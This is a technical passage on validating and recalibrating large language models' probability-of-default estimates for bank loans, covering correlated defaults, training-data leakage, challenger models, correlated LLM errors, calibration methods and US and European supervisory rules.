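Allowing for correlation in the test keeps validators from blaming the LLM for a recession, but the test will usually miss the bias. If the true average PD is 4% and the correlation is 0.1, the default rate exceeds the 7.6% threshold in only about 11% of years. In about 46% of years the rate is below 3%, so the illustrative LLM would appear to overstate default risk, and a run of such years could make its PDs look cautious.

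Averaging over several years improves detection, but slowly. If years were independent, the illustrative bank would need roughly 40 years of data for an 80% chance of detecting the bias at a correlation of 0.1, and roughly 20 years at 0.05.

*Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates* describes a multi-year test that avoids having to assume a correlation. It estimates the spread of yearly default rates, $\hat{\sigma}$, from the data and rejects a constant PD of $q$ if the average default rate over $T$ years exceeds

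$$q + \frac{\hat{\sigma}}{\sqrt{T}}\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is now the significance level. In a simulation with five years of data, a stated PD of 2% and a 10% significance level, this test rejected the PD 99% of the time when the true value was 5%, but only 30% of the time when it was 2.5%. Five years would normally be enough to expose an LLM that reported less than half the true PD. The illustrative LLM reports three quarters of it.

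Bad years also tend to follow one another, so several of them are weaker evidence of bias than they seem. Casellina and colleagues simulated a test that rejects a PD when the second-highest yearly default rate is too high. Its false alarm rate rose from about 5% to 11% when each year's economy depended partly on the previous year's. So even the agencies' "persistent deviations" can come from a long downturn instead of a biased model.

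A comparison within the same year removes much of this problem. Suppose the illustrative bank has another 2,000 loans to similar companies, for which an established scorecard also gave an average PD of 3%, and 60 of those borrowers default. Both groups went through the same economy, but the language model's group had 20 more defaults. The difference gives a $z$ of about 1.7, just enough to be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. This is lower than the earlier 2.6 because the number of defaults in both groups is subject to chance. However, a recession can explain the difference only if it hit the language model's group harder. The bank could make that less likely by assigning applications to the two models at random.

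### Outcomes in the training data

A bank can run the LLM on old loan files to get many years of results without waiting for new ones. But an LLM trained in 2026 may have processed news reports, court records and company filings about borrowers who failed in 2022. The test would then partly measure what the LLM can retrieve about the past, which won't help it assess next year's borrowers. Researchers call this problem leakage or look-ahead bias.

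Leakage can hide a signed bias. Suppose the LLM's training text reports 23 of the 80 defaults in the example, and the LLM gives each of those borrowers a PD of 90% instead of 3%. The expected number of defaults rises from 60 to 80, which brings the measured signed bias to zero. On new loans, the LLM would still understate PD by one percentage point. Leakage can also lower PDs, since a borrower that appears in later news as a going concern may get a PD near zero.

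The recent evidence in finance comes mainly from trading. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, developed a method that weakens the influence of memorized outcomes on an LLM's answers. They tested five LLMs on the shares of five very large companies. The correction cut the most affected model's average returns in the historical test by 67.1%. It made little difference to the three larger models' results from 2025, as one would expect if the method mostly removed memory and left skill in place.

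In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve small models from scratch, each on text up to the end of a different year from 2013 to 2024. In their forecasting test, models whose training data covered the outcome period showed an extra 26.4 basis points of apparent return per standard deviation. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) likewise warns that returns in historical tests often collapse once the test period passes the model's knowledge cutoff.

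The effect may be smaller for a bank's borrowers, because much less text exists about a local company with a $500,000 loan than about the world's largest listed firms. Leakage is a greater risk with public credit datasets. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* notes that LendingClub's loan records are publicly available and that researchers widely use them as a benchmark. Yang's test of GPT-3.5 also used LendingClub loans, although the model's weak ranking suggests it gained little from any leakage.

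The cleanest remedy is to test the LLM without web search access, using only loans whose outcomes came after its training ended, including post-training. There may be no such loans yet for a new commercial LLM, in which case the bank has to wait.

Removing names, addresses and dates from old files is quicker but less reliable. A file about the only shipyard in a small town identifies the company without naming it. Anonymizing also changes the text the LLM reads, which may itself change the PDs. A bank can still look for leakage by running each old file with and without the identifying details. If removing them lowers the PDs of companies that later failed but not those of similar companies that survived, leakage is the likely cause.

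Other remedies replace the model under test. The DatedGPT models have 1.3 billion parameters each, far fewer than a leading commercial LLM, so their signed bias is weak evidence of the signed bias in the LLM a bank would use. Li and colleagues' method changes how the LLM selects its words, which a bank usually can't do through a vendor's interface.

Testing on invented borrowers avoids both leakage and the effects of the economy. In the credit memos of Dai and colleagues, the exact PD is known (12.3% in one example), so a validator can compare it directly with the LLM's answer, without waiting for defaults or allowing for chance in who defaults. If the LLM's errors typically varied by two percentage points from memo to memo, 200 memos would measure its signed bias as precisely as about 19,000 independent real loans. But the researchers wrote the rule that determines default in these memos,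 so the test could alert a bank to possible bias in an LLM before use but can't show that the PDs are right for the bank's own borrowers.

### Biases that cancel between segments

The signed bias can be zero for the whole portfolio even when there are large errors within it. In a variant of the illustrative portfolio, suppose that half the 2,000 borrowers are manufacturers and half are restaurants, and the LLM gives them all a PD of 3%. During the year, 15 manufacturers and 45 restaurants default. The total is 60, as predicted, but the LLM overstated PD by 1.5 points for manufacturers and understated it by 1.5 points for restaurants. Separate binomial tests give $z$ values of about −2.8 for manufacturers and +2.8 for restaurants.

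The cancellation may not last, because the bank's prices affect who borrows. Manufacturers can get cheaper loans elsewhere, while restaurants have good reason to accept the bank's offer. If half the manufacturers left and each group's default rate stayed the same, the portfolio's default rate would rise to 3.5%, against an average PD of 3%. The signed bias would then be negative, even though the LLM had not changed.

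European practice guards against this by testing each rating grade as well as the whole portfolio. Casellina and colleagues count a grade as miscalibrated if its PD is too low, even when errors in other grades offset the error. Testing by grade isn't enough for an LLM, because the manufacturers and restaurants above would all be in the same grade. The validator also has to divide borrowers by industry, size or region.

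Testing more segments raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent segments and a 5% test for each, a perfect model would fail at least one test 64% of the time. *Validation of credit default probabilities via multiple testing procedures* (2010) applies statistical corrections for this problem to PDs. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which for 20 segments raises the required $z$ from 1.64 to 2.81. The test would then narrowly miss the bias for restaurants. A bank does better to test only a few segments, chosen in advance because it lends most there or has reason to expect an error.

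Defaults can be correlated within segments too, so 45 restaurant defaults may mean only that restaurants had a bad year. A validator could reduce this problem by comparing long loan files with short ones from the same industry and year. File length may matter because GPT-4.1 overestimated learners more when its prompt contained more context. If the LLM understates PD only for the long files, the economy is an unlikely explanation.

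## What can a challenger model show?

A bank can compare an LLM's default probabilities with a challenger model's as soon as both have scored the same files, without waiting a year for defaults. The comparison shows how far apart the two models are, but not which one is wrong. If both understate default by the same amount, it does not reveal the error. A challenger is therefore most useful when its errors come from a different source than the LLM's, and a second LLM is a poor choice in that respect.

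### Benchmarking and champion–challenger tests

In SR 11-7, the OCC (2011) and the Federal Reserve defined benchmarking as comparing a model's inputs and outputs with estimates from other data or models. Staff were to investigate any discrepancy, but a discrepancy didn't prove the model wrong, because the benchmark was only "an alternative prediction". A close match was evidence for the model, though the agencies warned that it could give a bank "a false degree of comfort".

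The agencies left this warning out of the 2026 replacement. The Federal Reserve's text mentions benchmarking once, as a check that may be more practical for some models than evaluating their theory. A validator can't evaluate the theory behind an LLM's PD, so a bank that chose to apply the new text to its LLM would depend heavily on benchmarking. But under the same text, banks should consider the combined risk of models that share data or methods, and two LLMs trained on much the same web pages fit that description.

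In the usual routine described in the OCC's withdrawn handbook, developers build a challenger alongside the main model and document the differences, and staff then monitor both. If the main model underperforms, the challenger can guide an overlay or take over temporarily.

"Champion/challenger" can also mean a live experiment. Experian's *Champion/Challenger collections strategy testing* (2009) describes trying a new debt collection strategy on a sample before using it on the whole portfolio. In a live lending test, each model decides its own share of applications, so the two end up with different borrowers, and the bank never learns whether the refused applicants would have repaid. Running both models on every application lets the bank compare them on the same people, but it still doesn't show whether those refused would have repaid.

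The main attraction of benchmarking against a challenger model is that it gives results earlier than back-testing. The FDIC (2024), in a credit card examination manual whose scoring chapter dates from 2007, calls benchmarking important for this reason.

### A gap is the difference between two biases

Suppose the true average PD of a portfolio is $\bar{q}$, and models A and B have biases $b_A$ and $b_B$. The gap between their average PDs is

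$$\bar{p}_A - \bar{p}_B = (\bar{q} + b_A) - (\bar{q} + b_B) = b_A - b_B.$$

The true PD cancels out of the gap, so we can't infer it from the gap. The table shows four possibilities for the illustrative portfolio, where the LLM's average PD is 3.0%.

| True average PD | Challenger's average PD | Gap (LLM minus challenger) | LLM's bias | Challenger's bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0% | 3.0% | 0 | −1.0 point | −1.0 point |
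| 4.0% | 4.0% | −1.0 point | −1.0 point | 0 |
| 3.0% | 4.0% | −1.0 point | 0 | +1.0 point |
| 4.0% | 2.0% | +1.0 point | −1.0 point | −2.0 points |

In the first row, two equally biased models agree perfectly. The bank cannot tell the second and third rows apart, although the LLM is biased in only one of them. In the last row, the LLM is biased but looks cautious because the challenger is even more biased.

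The advantage of the cancellation is that a recession or chance in who defaults can't create or hide a gap between the two models, because both scored the same borrowers.

Some methods of comparing models hide their average error. Yang compared GPT-3.5 with gradient-boosted regression, a standard machine-learning method, at predicting the return on LendingClub loans. GPT-3.5's raw predictions were so poor that Yang first fitted a straight line from predicted to actual returns for both methods, then scored the corrected predictions. GPT-3.5 explained 2.84% of the variation and the regression 3.48%. Yang also ran a forecast encompassing test, which estimates how much weight each forecast deserves in a combination of the two. GPT-3.5's weight was about 5% and statistically significant, so it added a little information. Because both procedures include a constant that absorbs any average error,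 a bank could use them to learn which model's predictions carried more information about individual loans, but not which model was biased.

### Scorecards, credit officers and market prices

A logistic scorecard fitted to the bank's own loans has zero bias on those loans, as shown earlier, because its average PD comes from their actual defaults. Any bias on new loans therefore comes from changes in the economy, the borrowers or the bank's lending. These changes have little to do with how an LLM reads a file, so the scorecard is a good challenger. The scorecard can still be wrong, and the FDIC warns that models built on years of growth may predict poorly in a recession.

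Building a scorecard is difficult because it takes a lot of data. According to the same manual, developers normally use at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. With 80 defaults a year, the illustrative bank would need more than 12 years to collect 1,000. It could buy a generic scorecard, but these usually rank borrowers well and get the default rate wrong. In the manual's example, a credit bureau's chart predicts that 1 in 20 customers with a certain score will go bad, while the bank sees 5 in 20. The bank would have to adjust the generic scorecard to its own default rate, which takes far fewer defaults than building a new scorecard.

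A scorecard stops being an independent check if its output is included in the LLM's prompt. Datta and Prahallad (2026), in *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, found that an LLM ranked borrowers by risk of credit card default less accurately than a random forest, another standard method (AUC 0.72 against 0.79). Adding the random forest's probability to the prompt raised the LLM's AUC to 0.78. This may be a sensible way to build a model, but the bank would then need a challenger whose output wasn't in the prompt.

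Credit officers may know things that aren't in the file, for example from visiting the borrower. They have to give their estimates before they see the LLM's, or they may adjust its figure instead of making their own. Most officers assign grades, so the bank also has to attach a default rate to each grade. If it takes those rates from its own records, the overall level of the estimates again comes from past defaults. The bank should choose officers who don't benefit from approvals.

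External ratings and market prices don't depend on the bank's staff or its LLM, but they rarely exist for a company with a $500,000 loan. *SR 26-2 Model Risk Management*, published by Credit Benchmark, makes this point about unrated borrowers in general, though Credit Benchmark has a commercial interest in supplying benchmarks. If a borrower has traded debt, an analyst can estimate its probability of default (PD) by dividing the extra yield investors demand by the loss given default (LGD). An extra yield of 2.4% and an LGD of 40% imply a PD of 6%. Investors also want payment for bearing risk, so this figure is usually higher than the true PD. If the true PD were 4%, an unbiased LLM's estimate would appear two percentage points too low. For most small-company lending, pooled default data from several banks would be a better external check.

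### Three LLMs on 568 questions

A second LLM is the easiest challenger to set up, since it can read the same files with the same prompt. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested whether different LLMs make the same mistakes, using 568 yes/no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The questions resolved between 2019 and 2025, and each had at least 20 human forecasters. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were each given the title and background of every question and returned a single probability for it.

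All three models overstated the probability of "yes" on average, GPT-4o by 11.8 percentage points, Claude by 7.1 and Gemini by 14.0. If the questions were independent, random variation would typically move these averages by less than two points. Across questions, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. Spiro concluded that the models behave as "a single oracle with noise".

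The direction of the bias may not carry over to default. On the scientific advances described earlier, GPT-4o answered "yes" too rarely.

Some answers may have been in the models' training data. Spiro flagged the 154 questions on which all three models were correct and gave a probability above 95% or below 5%. Without these questions, the mean correlation was 0.78. The check misses answers that were in only one or two models' training data. It also removes only correct answers, which makes the models look worse on the remaining 414 questions. On those, GPT-4o and Gemini had Brier scores of 0.242 and 0.248, barely better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%.

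The models are also several generations old, so their accuracy is a poor guide to that of current models. That does not necessarily mean newer models' errors are less alike.

Taken at face value, the correlation leaves little to gain from averaging. If $k$ models have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and pairwise correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average error is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1 + (k-1)\rho}{k}.$$

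With $k = 3$ and $\rho = 0.77$, this is $0.85\sigma^2$, a reduction of only about 15%. Three independent models would reduce it by 67%. Put another way, the three models are worth $3/(1 + 2 \times 0.77)$, or about 1.2 independent ones. (Spiro gives 1.3, which is $1/0.77$, the limit for an unlimited number of models.)

Averaging helps even less with the bias. The mean of the three signed errors is still +0.11, which is worse than using Claude alone. Adding more models cancels the bias only if some models have positive biases and others negative ones.

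### Why unrelated forecasters have correlated errors

The correlation of 0.77 overstates how alike the models' judgements are, because Spiro measured every model's error against the same outcomes. Two forecasters who always say 50% would both have an error of −0.5 when the event happens and +0.5 when it doesn't. Their errors would have a correlation of 1, although neither has made any judgement about the questions.

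The same thing happens, less completely, to real forecasters. Let $q$ be the true probability of an event, and call $p - q$ a forecaster's judgement error. The measured error, $p - y$, is the judgement error minus the surprise in the outcome, $y - q$, which is the same for everyone. If judgement errors have variance $v$ and correlation $r$, and the surprises have variance $N$ and are unrelated to the judgement errors, the measured correlation is

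$$\rho = \frac{rv + N}{v + N}.$$

Even if the judgement errors are unrelated ($r = 0$), $\rho$ is positive.

As a rough calculation, suppose the Metaculus crowd's probabilities were exactly right. Then $N$ would equal the crowd's Brier score, 0.084. The LLMs' errors had a total variance of about 0.16, so $v$ would be about 0.08. Even if the models' judgement errors were unrelated, their total errors would have a correlation of about 0.5. The observed correlation of 0.77 would correspond to an $r$ of about 0.5, though the crowd wasn't perfect, so the true $r$ is probably somewhat higher. That is a substantial overlap, but averaging three such models would still reduce the variance of their judgement errors by about a third, while leaving the average bias at +0.11.

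For loans, the measured correlation is almost meaningless. Suppose every borrower has a true PD of 4%, and two models make unrelated judgement errors of about two percentage points. Then $N$ is $0.04 \times 0.96 = 0.0384$ and $v$ is 0.0004, so their measured errors have a correlation of 0.99, and even an ideal challenger would look like a copy of the LLM.

Spiro compares the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on different questions. High correlations also occur without LLMs. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) found a cluster of 14 infectious-disease forecasting models whose errors had an average correlation of 0.86.

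Shared outcomes also weaken another of Spiro's findings, one that would matter for credit officers. Across five subject areas, the human crowd's biases had a correlation of 0.87 with the LLMs' biases before the launch of ChatGPT and −0.28 afterwards. Spiro infers that LLMs learned their biases from people. However, Spiro used the same LLM figures for both periods, and about three quarters of the questions came from the earlier period. Chance runs of "yes" or "no" would therefore have raised the earlier correlation more. With only five subject areas, the drop may also be noise. It is still plausible that officers and LLMs lean the same way, but these correlations are weak evidence for it.

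A fairer measure would correlate the judgement errors themselves, which requires known probabilities like those in the credit memos of Dai and colleagues. An analyst could subtract the exact PD from each model's answer, average the differences to get each model's signed bias, and correlate what remains after removing that bias. On real loans, a bank could calculate the covariance between two LLMs' errors and subtract the covariance between the first LLM's errors and a scorecard's errors on the same loans. The subtraction cancels the surprises in the loan outcomes, so a positive result means that the first LLM shares more error with the second than with the scorecard.

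### Other evidence of shared errors

Multiple-choice questions have fixed answers, so chance outcomes can't explain why models make the same errors on them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reached the same conclusion with a different measure, so there is little reason to expect better models to solve the problem. Part of the agreement may come from the questions, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

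Kim and colleagues also had 20 LLMs rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, a task closer to reading a loan file. For a typical pair of LLMs, the differences between their ratings and a human's had a correlation of about 0.65. But this again subtracts the same human rating from both models' ratings.

The design-effect method, which compares the spread of votes with the spread expected from independent voters, has a similar flaw. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) used it to estimate that five LLMs were worth about 1.6 independent evaluations. But five models that classified every package correctly would always agree, so the method would count them as one evaluation.

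The most relevant evidence on averages comes from *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026), in which 15 open models gave rough estimates of 529 quantities. Every model's estimates were too high on average, so a consensus of all 15 was as biased as the average member. The models' errors on individual questions had correlations of 0.60 to 0.69, even after correcting for a shared tendency to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with teams that each used only one of them, but no mixture beat the most accurate model.

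In one experiment, copies of the same model debated their answers. Three rounds cut the spread of answers by 93% but left the error they shared almost unchanged. A bank that had LLMs discuss each loan until they agreed could end up with a unanimous PD that was as biased as before.

Agreement between different models is better evidence of correctness on some tasks than it is for PDs. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that it was the best practical way to pick correct solutions on seven reasoning benchmarks. Agreement is informative on a maths problem because wrong solutions can differ in many ways, so two models are less likely to reach the same one. With PDs, two models can easily agree on 3% when the truth is 4%.

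Disagreement between LLMs doesn't prove that they are independent either. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) defines a crowd's diversity as weak correlation between its members' errors, which is different from spread among their estimates. A second LLM might give different PDs for most of the illustrative borrowers and still average 3.0%.

### What a disagreement justifies

How much of a gap to blame on the LLM depends on how biased each model is likely to be. Suppose a validator starts with no view on the direction of either bias and describes their likely sizes by standard deviations $s_A$ for the LLM and $s_B$ for the challenger, with correlation $c$ between them. If the biases are normally distributed, the best estimate of the LLM's bias after seeing a gap $d$ is

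$$d\,\frac{s_A^2 - c\,s_A s_B}{s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2c\,s_A s_B}.$$

The table applies this to the illustrative gap of −1.0 point, with $s_A$ = 1.0 point. The standard deviations and correlations are invented. The correlation $c$ describes average biases and is not the 0.77 from the Metaculus study.

| Challenger | $s_B$ | $c$ | Estimated LLM bias | Remaining uncertainty (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
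| Scorecard fitted to the bank's defaults | 0.5 | 0 | −0.8 point | 0.45 point |
| Equally uncertain but unrelated model | 1.0 | 0 | −0.5 point | 0.71 point |
| Second LLM | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.5 point | 0.95 point |

The remaining uncertainty does not depend on the size of the gap, even if the gap is zero. Agreement with the scorecard would therefore more than halve the validator's uncertainty, while agreement with the second LLM would reduce it by only 5%. The scorecard is the best of the four challengers for the illustrative bank, provided the bank has enough past defaults to set the scorecard's level. Officers who estimate PDs without seeing the LLM's can supplement it. A second LLM can reveal that one model has misread a file, but its agreement with the first is weak evidence that their average PD is right.

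A gap between the LLM's PDs and the challenger's justifies an investigation, and tighter limits on the LLM during that investigation, but it doesn't by itself justify adjusting the LLM's PDs to match. The validator should first check that both models predict the same event over the same 12 months, and then identify the borrowers that account for the gap.

Those borrowers also allow a sharper outcome test. Suppose the scorecard gives 1,500 of the illustrative borrowers the same 3% PD as the LLM but gives the other 500 a PD of 7%, for an average of 4.0%. A year later, 45 of the 1,500 and 35 of the 500 have defaulted, accounting for all 80 defaults. Comparing the two groups' default rates gives a $z$ of about 4.0, against 2.6 for the whole portfolio. Because both groups are observed over the same year, a recession could explain the difference only if it hit the 500 harder. If only 15 of the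 500 had defaulted, the 3% the LLM predicted, the scorecard would need correcting instead.

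## Can the bias be corrected?

A bank can remove a known bias from an LLM's average PD by adding one number to the log-odds. Measuring that number is harder, and being sure that it will be right for next year's borrowers is harder still. How much error a bank can accept, and in which direction, also depends on what it uses the PDs for.

### Shifts, stretches and overlays

An intercept shift adds the same constant $c$ to the log-odds of every PD:

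$$\text{logit}\,\tilde{p}_i = \text{logit}\,p_i + c.$$

In the illustrative portfolio, a PD of 3% has log-odds of −3.48 and a PD of 4% has −3.18, so $c$ is about +0.30. The shift multiplies every borrower's odds of default by about 1.35 and leaves the borrowers' ranking unchanged.

The bank can take its 4% target from the LLM's first year of results or from a longer record of defaults on similar loans. The longer record is usually better. If the LLM's PDs were right and a weak economy caused the 20 extra defaults, a shift of +0.30 would create a bias of +1.0 point in a normal year.

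*Are Calibrated Decision Models Calibrated on Markets?* (2026) applies a shift of this kind to weekly stock market forecasts. It subtracts the average log-odds of the forecasts so far and adds the log-odds of the historical frequency. This correction was available after four forecasts, while the more flexible methods needed at least 26 known outcomes. But the formula matches the average log-odds to the historical frequency, not the average probability, and for loans the difference can be large. Suppose the LLM gave half the illustrative borrowers a probability of 1% and half 5%. A shift of +0.30 would raise the average probability from 3.0% to 4.0%, but the formula would give a shift of +0.59, which would raise it to 5.2%.

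Platt scaling is a logistic regression of the outcomes on the model's log-odds. It stretches or compresses the PDs as well as shifting them:

$$\text{logit}\,\hat{p}_i = a\,\text{logit}\,p_i + b.$$

In the earlier example of overconfidence, the LLM assigned PDs of 1% and 7% to borrowers whose true PDs were 2% and 6%. Platt scaling with $a = 0.57$ and $b = -1.28$ recovers the true values. The signed bias in that example was zero even though $b$ is not, so $b$ measures bias only when $a$ is 1.

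Isotonic regression doesn't assume a formula and requires only that the correction never reverses the order of two borrowers' PDs. The analyst sorts borrowers by PD and merges neighbouring groups whose default rates are in the wrong order. For example, if equal-sized groups with PDs of 2%, 3% and 4% default at rates of 2.5%, 5% and 4%, the last two are merged and given a PD of 4.5%. According to *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), the method can correct any distortion that preserves the order, but it is more prone to overfitting. When defaults are rare, it can also give a whole group a PD of zero because nobody in it happened to default.

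*Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) found a similar trade-off in conventional machine-learning models. Platt scaling cut the calibration error from 0.157 to 0.039, and isotonic regression cut it to 0.032. But on log loss, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, Platt scaling did better (0.104 against 0.113) and varied less. With only 80 defaults, the illustrative bank should prefer a method with one or two parameters.

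An overlay adjusts the model's output without changing the model, for example by adding one percentage point to every PD. The table compares an overlay with the intercept shift.

| LLM's PD | After a shift of +0.30 | After an overlay of +1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | 2% |
| 3% | 4.0% | 4% |
| 10% | 13.0% | 11% |

Both corrections work for a portfolio in which every PD is 3%, but they produce very different PDs for safe and risky borrowers. The bank can't tell which correction is right from the signed bias alone. It needs default rates at several PD levels or a reliable estimate of the slope $a$.

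### Reconciling an inverted pair

A bank could also ask the LLM for the probability of default and of repayment, then adjust the answers to add up to 100%. Suppose an LLM gives an event a 70% chance and its opposite 45%. The second answer implies 55% for the event, and averaging 70% and 55% gives 62.5%. This adjustment needs no outcome data, so a bank could make it from the first day.

The result is coherent but may still be wrong. If the answer about repayment is off by $a$ points and the answer about default by $b$ (the earlier notation for Skew), the averaged PD is off by $(b - a)/2$. The error disappears only if both answers are wrong by the same amount in the same direction. The table applies this to the four invented sets of answers from earlier, where the true average PD is 4.0%.

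| PD answer | Repayment answer | PD after averaging | Bias before | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0% | 97.0% | 3.0% | −1.0 point | −1.0 point |
| 3.0% | 99.0% | 2.0% | −1.0 point | −2.0 points |
| 3.0% | 95.0% | 4.0% | −1.0 point | 0 |
| 5.0% | 97.0% | 4.0% | +1.0 point | 0 |

Averaging corrects the bias in two cases, leaves it unchanged in one and doubles it in the other. The result also depends on how the bank reconciles the answers. If it instead divided each answer by their sum, the PD in the third row would be 3.1%.

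Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested reconciliation on 1,587 forecasting questions with known outcomes. For each question, they had GPT-5.1 forecast related events as well, including the opposite outcome. They changed the forecasts by the smallest amount that made them consistent, which for a single pair is the averaging described above. This improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. When they asked GPT-5.1 to reconcile its own forecasts, it removed every inconsistency but made the score 4.0% worse.

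Training a smaller model to revise the forecasts after reading GPT-5.1's reasoning worked better, improving the score by 9.3%. But the gain was just as large (9.7%) without the training penalty for inconsistency, so consistency wasn't what made the forecasts more accurate. GPT-5.1 was also less accurate on the opposite questions (Brier score 0.176) than on the originals (0.152). A bank that averages in the repayment answer may therefore be adding a worse estimate to a better one.

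### Experiments on recalibrating LLMs

Recalibration against known outcomes has worked better when the new cases resemble the old ones. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) applied Platt scaling to seven models' probabilities on 6,000 cases, fitting it on some cases and testing it on others. Calibration error fell by a factor of 5.1 to 10.9 for the four models without special training, and by 1.3 to 3.1 for the three with it. The models' ability to rank cases hardly changed. After the correction, one version of Qwen3 was still only slightly more informative than always answering 50%, with a Brier score of 0.23 against 0.25.

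In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), a sample of 1,000 labelled cases was enough to correct the bias. On one task, rating the emotional arousal in a text, either Platt scaling or isotonic regression reduced the calibration error of a small DeepSeek model's stated confidence from 0.464 to about 0.02. Temperature scaling only reduced it to 0.398. This method stretches or compresses the log-odds but has no intercept, so it can't move a probability from one side of 50% to the other and is a poor remedy for a large error in one direction.

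Liu and colleagues got contrary results when they recalibrated older LLMs on eight sets of forecasting questions, four of which differed from the main benchmarks. On those four, Platt scaling raised GPT-4o-mini's average calibration error from 17.7% to 33.8%, and isotonic regression raised it by a similar amount, but temperature scaling reduced it to 11.8%. Even on the four main datasets, Platt scaling raised the error from 19.7% to 25.6%.

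The results suggest why. After Platt scaling, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash had exactly the same accuracy on each of the four unfamiliar datasets, between 39.8% and 46.9%. Two different models would be unlikely to match four times unless the correction had pushed nearly every forecast to the same side of 50%. The fitted intercept reflects how often events occurred in the data used to fit it, and that frequency was probably wrong for the new questions. A bank would make the same mistake if it fitted a correction on loans from a boom, or on mortgages, and applied it to loans to small companies in a recession.

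Corrections borrowed from other studies are even riskier. Yuan and colleagues also tried multiplying GPT-5.1's log-odds by $\sqrt{3}$, a figure from earlier research on LLMs whose probabilities are too close to 50%. This made the Brier score 1.7% worse. In the illustrative portfolio, it would reduce a PD of 3% to 0.24%.

The way researchers split their data can make a correction look more effective than it is. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) notes that its own results may be optimistic, because forecasts about the same question could appear in both the fitting data and the test data. A bank would have a similar problem if it fitted and tested a correction on loans from the same year, because those loans were subject to the same economic conditions. It should test on loans from a later year.

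In credit, the best recent evidence comes from models that are pre-trained on tables and are not LLMs. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* found that TabPFN-3, the most accurate model in its comparison, understated the average default rate in all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average. A second model, TabICLv2, understated it in 13 datasets but overstated it by 4.38 points in the last, a set of vehicle loans. A correction based on the other 13 would have made that error worse. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) advises lenders to calibrate on a single held-out portion of the data before deployment. But the study didn't apply this correction, and its one dataset had no dates, so it offers no evidence that the correction would hold over time.

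### How supervisors treat a known bias

The US agencies do not object in principle to a corrected model. In SR 11-7's cover letter, the Federal Reserve wrote that when outcomes consistently fall outside a bank's thresholds, adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment "is warranted". The 2026 text softens this to "may be warranted". The Federal Reserve also lists overlays among the responses to a model that no longer performs as expected, and says outcomes analysis can support an overlay on a vendor's model. A bank applying this standard to a commercial LLM could rarely choose redevelopment, because it can change the prompt or the vendor but can't retrain the model.

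SR 11-7 was more cautious about deliberately pessimistic estimates. The full text, which the FDIC (2024) also publishes, calls conservatism a useful tool but "not an excuse to avoid improving models". The agencies said banks should define and measure any conservatism they claimed, because an assumption that starts out conservative may not stay so. For example, the illustrative bank would be wrong to add one point to every PD and call the result conservative, because the point only cancels the bias. The agencies also warned that excessive conservatism can lead staff to discount a model's output. The 2026 text doesn't mention conservatism.

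European rules for capital models treat correcting a bias and allowing for uncertainty as separate steps. Under the European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures* (2017), a bank first makes an "appropriate adjustment", upwards or downwards, to reach its best estimate, and must provide evidence that the result is more accurate. It then adds a margin of conservatism, which can never lower the estimated probability of default. The margin covers deficiencies in data and methods, changes such as looser lending standards, and ordinary statistical error. It must also cover any uncertainty the adjustment introduces.

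In the illustrative portfolio, the adjustment raises the average PD from 3.0% to 4.0%. If defaults were independent, the standard error of the observed default rate would be 0.44 percentage points. A bank that chose the top of a one-sided 90% range would then add about 0.6 points for statistical error and arrive at 4.6%. With an asset correlation of 0.1, the top of the same range based on a single year would be about 10.5%. One year is therefore not enough for calibration, and the EBA expects banks to calibrate PDs to the long-run average default rate. It also expects them to ensure that excessive adjustments don't distort their estimates.

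Neither step excuses a bank from fixing the underlying problem, and the EBA expects a plan to do so within a reasonable time. This is a serious obstacle to using a commercial LLM, because only the developer can change whatever causes the bias. The EBA's *Simplification and assessment of the credit risk framework* (2026) consulted on simplifying the margin of conservatism, among other parts of the capital framework. The consultation closed in May 2026, and the EBA described its ideas as preliminary.

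### Which errors are acceptable

The table shows what the illustrative bank would calculate from three average PDs when the true average is 4.0%. The capital figures use the same assumptions as before.

| Use | PD of 3.0% | PD of 4.0% | PD of 5.0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required capital | $91 million | $99 million | $107 million |
| Allowance for first-year losses | $12 million | $16 million | $20 million |
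| Yearly charge for expected loss on a $500,000 loan | $6,000 | $8,000 | $10,000 |

Capital rules tolerate the right-hand column much better than the left. A bank that holds $8 million too much capital is safer, though less profitable. The EBA builds this preference into its margin of conservatism. Even so, a bank can't leave an overstated PD uncorrected and call the excess its margin, because it must first produce a best estimate.

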